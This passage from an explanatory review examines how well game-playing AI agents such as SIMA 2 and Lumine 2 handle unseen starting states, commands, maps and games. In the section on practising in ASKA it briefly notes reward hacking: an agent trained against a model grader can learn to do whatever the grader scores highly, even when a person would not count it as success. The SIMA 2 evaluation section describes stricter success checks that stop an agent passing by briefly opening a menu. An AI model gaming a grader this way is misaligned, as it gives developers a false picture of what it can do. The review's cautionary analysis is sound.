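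The injected errors in these tests are also simpler than natural ones. A 4-centimeter slip leaves the object on the table where the robot can grasp it again, and a pillar in front of the camera requires a new view. ForkCast has two repairs, one for each of its two disturbances. In one of LIBERO-Recover's natural failures, the robot had grabbed a bowl instead of the cream cheese and left the two close together. A policy with recovery training kept reaching for the cheese and hitting the bowl, which it needed to move aside first.

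Recova can learn repairs like that, but each one has to be discovered first. Its agent developed 25 skills in simulation for just four tasks, and many more things can go wrong in a kitchen.

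## Do game-playing agents cope with worlds they have not seen?

Game-playing agents can apply much of what they have learned to new regions of a familiar game, and the newest ones make hours of progress in games they have never played. There is much less evidence that they can learn a new game within a few attempts, as people do.

Researchers use "unseen" for at least four different things. Suppose an agent has learned to chop wood in a survival game. With a new starting state, its character begins in another clearing with other tools, but everything else is familiar. A new command uses words the agent has not met, such as "find us something to burn". In RoboFollow, even new combinations of familiar words made robot policies fail. With a new map, the agent is in a region it has never visited, but it knows the controls and rules. A new game also changes the look, the menus and the rules, so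 the agent may have to discover that trees now need a different tool. New maps and new games are both held-out environments, but a new game is usually much harder.

### How SIMA 2 learned to play

Google DeepMind's first agent of this kind, SIMA 1 (2024), followed hundreds of short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in several 3D games. It learned language from scratch, from the descriptions attached to recorded play, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in those descriptions and it could not reply to the user. *SIMA 2* describes a successor that starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model with broad knowledge of language and the world. The successor's training has three parts.

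1. **Human play.** Most of the data are recordings of people playing. Some players described their own actions afterward. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out. The paired recordings show more clearly how words should guide actions, because each instruction came before the behavior it describes. The team then cut most of the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each.
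2. **Reasoning and dialogue.** The recordings don't show what a player was thinking. For a small set of good examples, a larger Gemini model therefore wrote reasoning and dialogue that fitted what the player could see at the time. These examples include corrected errors, and moments when the player does nothing because the task is finished.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent practices tasks that consist of a saved game, an instruction and a piece of software that checks the result. It earns a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the scene.

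The team also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the agent would not forget what Gemini knew. This only partly worked, as the finished agent scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The team calls these losses modest, but they matter because the agent is supposed to draw on Gemini's knowledge to handle new games.

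### Familiar games from new starting points

The team tested SIMA 2 in its training games from saved states that were not in its training data. In research environments, software could read the result directly from the game. In commercial games, it had to check for on-screen text, certain colors or the agent's key presses. Where no program could judge a task, five people rated each video.

The tests were stricter than those for SIMA 1. For some tasks, the text that signals success had to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent could not pass by opening the right menu and closing it again. In others, the agent failed if it took too many actions after finishing, which tested whether it could detect that the task was done. The team also added many more chains of instructions, in which the agent receives each instruction after completing the one before and succeeds only if it completes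 them all.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate and came close to the rate of experienced players under the same time limits. But some limits were as short as three seconds, and people often ran out of time because of slow connections or brief inattention. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 therefore nearly matches experienced players at short, timed tasks, which is a narrower achievement than playing the games as well as they do.

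The agent came closest to human performance at interacting with things and managing objects, and was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the deer if it bolts.

Google DeepMind (2026) has since described SIMA 2 as achieving "human-like play" in games including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Hydroneer. SIMA 2 was trained on all three, so the description applies to new starting states in worlds it had already seen.

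### New ways of asking

SIMA 2 can also follow commands unlike those in its game data. When told to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that the user meant the red house and walked there. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game data were in English, and it interpreted an ax emoji and a tree emoji as a command to chop down a tree. In another example, the user drew a tree on the screen and asked the agent to find one like it and do something appropriate.

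These are selected examples without success rates, and the required action was familiar in all of them. They show that Gemini can turn an odd request into an ordinary one, which is useful. It would be worth measuring how reliably SIMA 2 does this.

The evidence on clarifying questions is weaker still. *SIMA 2* states that the agent can ask one when a request is ambiguous, but the reported measurements cover only tasks that the agent completes by acting. The dialogue it describes in detail began with a clear request. A user in No Man's Sky asked the agent to examine some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. The agent walked over, read the text on the screen and answered that they were plants containing carbon. This example shows the agent looking before it answers, but not whether it would ask "Which ones?" if there were two groups of these objects.

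### Two games SIMA 2 had never played

For a stricter test, the team kept two games out of training entirely. One was ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, with 50 tasks from the MineDojo collection, each started in 15 random worlds.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 succeeded only at collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks at least once. SIMA 2's success rate across all 750 attempts could be as low as 3.5%, because a task counts among the 26 even if it was completed only once.

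People found the tasks hard too. The team recruited players who had experience with other games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, the players completed about 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks and about 19% of 16 sampled Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance in a new game is approaching that of a person.

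However, the comparison measures people when they are weakest, because it includes only their first attempts. The team excluded later attempts because people learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks and then no longer counted as beginners. SIMA 2 has only a short memory of what it has done, so it can't improve in the same way during a session. The team warns against reading much into the comparison, since people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

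The two games complement each other as tests. The web is full of writing about Minecraft, so Gemini's training data covered it extensively before SIMA 2 played it. ASKA came out in an early version only in June 2024, so the training data probably contained much less about it. But ASKA is closer to the games SIMA 2 trained on than Minecraft is. Like Valheim, which SIMA 2 had practiced extensively, it is a survival game about Vikings who gather wood and build shelters.

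In 2025, knowing about games was not enough for a model to play them well. Without training on game data, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even though the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. They concluded that developers have to train a model specifically to act in such worlds.

That conclusion now looks too strong. *AutoPILOT* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games without training them to play. The models acted by writing code, so one model call could carry out a whole plan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 80.0% of the tasks in real time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. With an older setup, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 84.1% when the game paused between its decisions but only 42.9% when the game kept running, so slow reactions were a large part of that setup's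 problem. Browser games are simpler than No Man's Sky and the tasks are short, so these results don't show that a model without game training could match SIMA 2 in a large 3D world.

### Stranger worlds

ASKA and Minecraft are both games about gathering and building, like many of SIMA 2's training games, so the team also tried The Gunk, in which the player cleans up a planet with a handheld suction device. A person did the planning and told the agent what to do at each stage, and the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It had never used such a device, but it worked out from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should hold down the left mouse button.

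The team also tested SIMA 2 in Genie 3, a world model that generates an interactive scene from a text description or an image. The agent had trained only in games and research environments, yet it could walk to named places in photorealistic streets and landscapes. Genie 3 had just created these scenes, so they could not have been in any training data.

The scenes looked new but had few new rules. The tasks mostly involved finding something and walking to it, with the same keys as in a game, and the team does not give a success rate for this first test. The results are encouraging evidence that SIMA 2's vision is not limited to game graphics, but they do not show how it would cope with worlds where familiar actions have unfamiliar effects.

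### Practicing in a new world without human players

An agent that does badly in a new game might still improve by practicing there. SIMA 2's developers tested this in ASKA with a loop that requires no further human play:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and suggests a task the agent could probably manage.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
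4. The developers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

They first ran the loop on a fixed list of tasks, such as picking berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

One reason for caution is that the same kind of Gemini model both trained the agent and graded it. An agent trained with a particular grader can learn to do whatever that grader scores highly, including things a person would not count as success. The developers had checked the grader against human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

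A second experiment is less open to this problem. The developers let Gemini choose the practice tasks, then had a person instruct the improved agent to advance through the game. It got considerably further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The practice evidently taught it real skills, including how to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu. But ASKA was then no longer an unseen game, so the result is better evidence of how an agent can become familiar with a world than of how it copes with a new one.

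The developers also tested whether practice in some worlds helps in others. SIMA 2 practiced in cities generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practiced, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is the cleaner test of transfer, although Gemini graded the results and the tasks mainly involved navigation.

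*SIMA 2* reports that its agent still struggles with very long tasks, especially those that require many steps of reasoning and checking that the goal has been reached. The agent also has a short memory, because processing more history would make it too slow for a live game. A partial remedy is to have Gemini Pro process the recent video at intervals, give the agent its next instruction and write a summary to use next time. In the paper's example, the two models followed a diagram to build a campfire.

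### Lumine and the new region

*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent for much longer tasks than SIMA 2's. The agent learned almost everything from one game, Genshin Impact, a large fantasy adventure. It trained on 1,731 hours of human play, then 200 hours of play with instructions and finally 15 hours with written reasoning. Like SIMA 2, it sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It reasons in words only when it needs to, so it can usually keep up with the game.

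On short instructions in Genshin Impact, Lumine succeeded more than 80% of the time. Its longer runs show how far it could get from its training data:

| What Lumine played | What it had seen in training | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| First act of the Mondstadt story | Recordings of play and written reasoning | 1 hour |
| Second and third acts | Recordings of play only | 4 hours |
| First mission in Liyue, another region | Nothing from the region | 1 hour |
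| A mission in Wuthering Waves | Nothing from the game | 100 minutes |
| First chapter of Honkai: Star Rail | Nothing from the game | 5 hours |

Lumine completed all of these. Liyue is a new map, while Wuthering Waves and Honkai: Star Rail are new games. Five hours in a new game is a far longer test than SIMA 2's tasks in ASKA. But both new games are closely related to Lumine's old one, Genshin Impact. The same company made Honkai: Star Rail, and Wuthering Waves has a similar open world and style of combat. Completing a story once also doesn't show how often the agent would complete it again.

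### Lumine 2 and a whole game

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), the successor to Lumine, describes an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. The agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also played through Mondstadt from a new account in 14.3 hours, much longer than the five hours of story Lumine had completed there, probably because an agent starting from a new account has to build up its characters along the way.

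Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that an average player needs about 27.3 hours for the story. Lumine 2 received no data from inside the game and ran on the same consumer graphics card as the game.

Lumine 2 has two kinds of memory. One holds the last 24 seconds of play, or about 120 images at five per second. The other reaches back several minutes but keeps far less detail. The games site AUTOMATON explains in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も* that this longer memory stores up to 15 records of moments when the agent stopped to reason, including what it thought and did. If the agent decides to go around a locked gate and look for a back door, the images of the gate soon disappear from its memory, but the decision remains, so the agent doesn't try the gate again.

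Both memories share a limited amount of space, which the team manages with a method called Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid. The name suggests that one part continuously drops old material as new material arrives, while the other fills up and is then cut back, so that the agent can play for any length of time without slowing down.

The Cyberpunk run is impressive evidence about long tasks but weak evidence about unseen worlds, because Lumine 2 had apparently trained on the game. It also finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion it had not trained on, which is more relevant here. Phantom Liberty has its own district, characters and missions but the same shooting, driving and menus as Cyberpunk 2077, so it counts here as a new map and a new story in a familiar game.

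The results for new games are less complete. Faisal reports that the team tested the agent on 35 games, 14 of them absent from training, and that it made hours of progress in each. Zou names Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero among the unseen ones. Hours of progress could mean that the agent finished half the story or that it spent much of the time stuck on the second boss. According to Faisal, the team has not published success rates for each game or the number of retries.

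| Agent and world | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 in its training games | Starting state | About twice SIMA 1's success rate, close to people with the same time limits |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft | Game | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 |
| Lumine in Liyue | Map | Finished a one-hour mission |
| Lumine in Honkai: Star Rail | Game, from the same developer | Finished the five-hour first chapter |
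| Lumine 2 in Phantom Liberty | Map and story | Finished the main story |
| Lumine 2 in 14 other games | Game | Hours of progress in each |

### Memory or motor control?

Zou concludes from Lumine 2's recurring failures that the main obstacles are now memory and in-context learning, rather than precise control of the keyboard and mouse. In-context learning means learning from what happens during a session without further training.

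This fits the results from SIMA 2's human players, who stopped being beginners after two or three tasks. It also fits the Minecraft experiments in which agents with searchable files got much further than agents without them. Suppose a boss in a new game can be hurt only from behind. A person who discovers this will use it in every later attempt. Lumine 2 may discover it too, but the discovery will drop out of its memory within minutes unless it reasons about the trick again.

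Agents still have trouble with control, though. AUTOMATON tests five skills: close combat, shooting, menus, navigation and driving. Continued training on recorded play improved all five, but a later stage of training lowered the shooting score while raising most of the others. According to AUTOMATON's headline, performance also varies from game to game and the agent can be rather clumsy.

Story games can also hide poor control, because a player who dies usually restarts shortly before that point and can keep trying, as the Minecraft team did. Without retry counts, it's hard to say how much of Lumine 2's success came from good control and how much from repeated attempts.

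### Is this a general ability?

There are three reasons to be careful about inferring that an agent that can play 35 games could manage in almost any world.

In most games, the same four keys move the player, the mouse turns the camera and an on-screen message shows which key opens a door. An agent with experience of 134 games has probably met most of these conventions, so a "new" game may contain few surprises. This is real transfer, and it would be useful to a company that wants to test an unfinished game, but it depends on designers having made their games alike.

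One way to measure this transfer is to compare an agent trained on many games with one trained from scratch. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rates were up to 52% higher than those of models trained from scratch, according to the project page. This is the largest relative gain, so if a model trained from scratch completed 40% of tasks, NitroGen would complete about 61%. Experience of other games evidently helps, but the model still has much to learn in a new one. NitroGen takes only images as input, so its results show how well it plays, not how well it follows commands.

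Games also supply their own instructions. Cyberpunk 2077 displays the current objective as text and marks where to go. When the player gets there, the next objective appears. A 24-hour story therefore becomes a long series of short tasks, each with a clear command and a known destination, as if a perfect planner were directing the agent.

This helps explain how an agent that remembers only a few minutes can finish such a story. The last 24 seconds are about 1/3,500 of a run that long. The game keeps track of the player's progress, including which missions are complete, what the player is carrying and where to go next. The four Gemini agents in Minecraft had much less of this help and had to work out for themselves that they needed blaze rods and ender pearls.

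Lumine presents this structure as an advantage, arguing that missions in commercial games progress from simple to complex, like a course for human learners, and so are natural tests of long-term planning. This is a good argument for using games to test whether skills build on one another, but it is less convincing for planning, because the designers of a story game have already done most of the planning. Many games allow players to switch the markers off, so researchers could measure how much they matter by comparing results with and without them.

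Tom's Hardware reports that the developer behind GPT-6 Astra's World of Warcraft run defends the run's use of the server's quest files as "arguably similar to how a human might spend hours on Wowhead", a website about the game. The comparison is reasonable for a famous game, but neither a person nor an agent would have such a source in an undocumented world.

The remaining problem is the text the base models were trained on. Phantom Liberty came out in 2023, and Lumine 2 is built on a language model from 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Lumine 2 was not trained on gameplay from the expansion, but its base model's training data very probably included descriptions of the story and advice on how to finish it. Phantom Blade Zero came out in 2026, so it better tests whether the agent can manage without such information.

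Training on text about a game can't fully explain how well an agent plays it. Gemini had been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft and many other games, but it could barely play SIMA 2's training games before it was trained to play them. Conversely, a current agent can finish at least a small game that its training text didn't cover. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes an agent that completed the main quest line of the game Dogwood with no prior information about it and no instruction except to "win the game". It explored for more than 45 minutes, completing one quest after another, at a median cost of $0.69. These runs left out the fights, which the developers considered easy to win with enough practice.

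Dogwood also gave a rare example of an agent following a user's wishes in a game it didn't know. The agent fought its way to a confrontation with the Goblin King when the user asked for a heroic conquest, and ended the game through diplomacy when asked to avoid unnecessary conflict.
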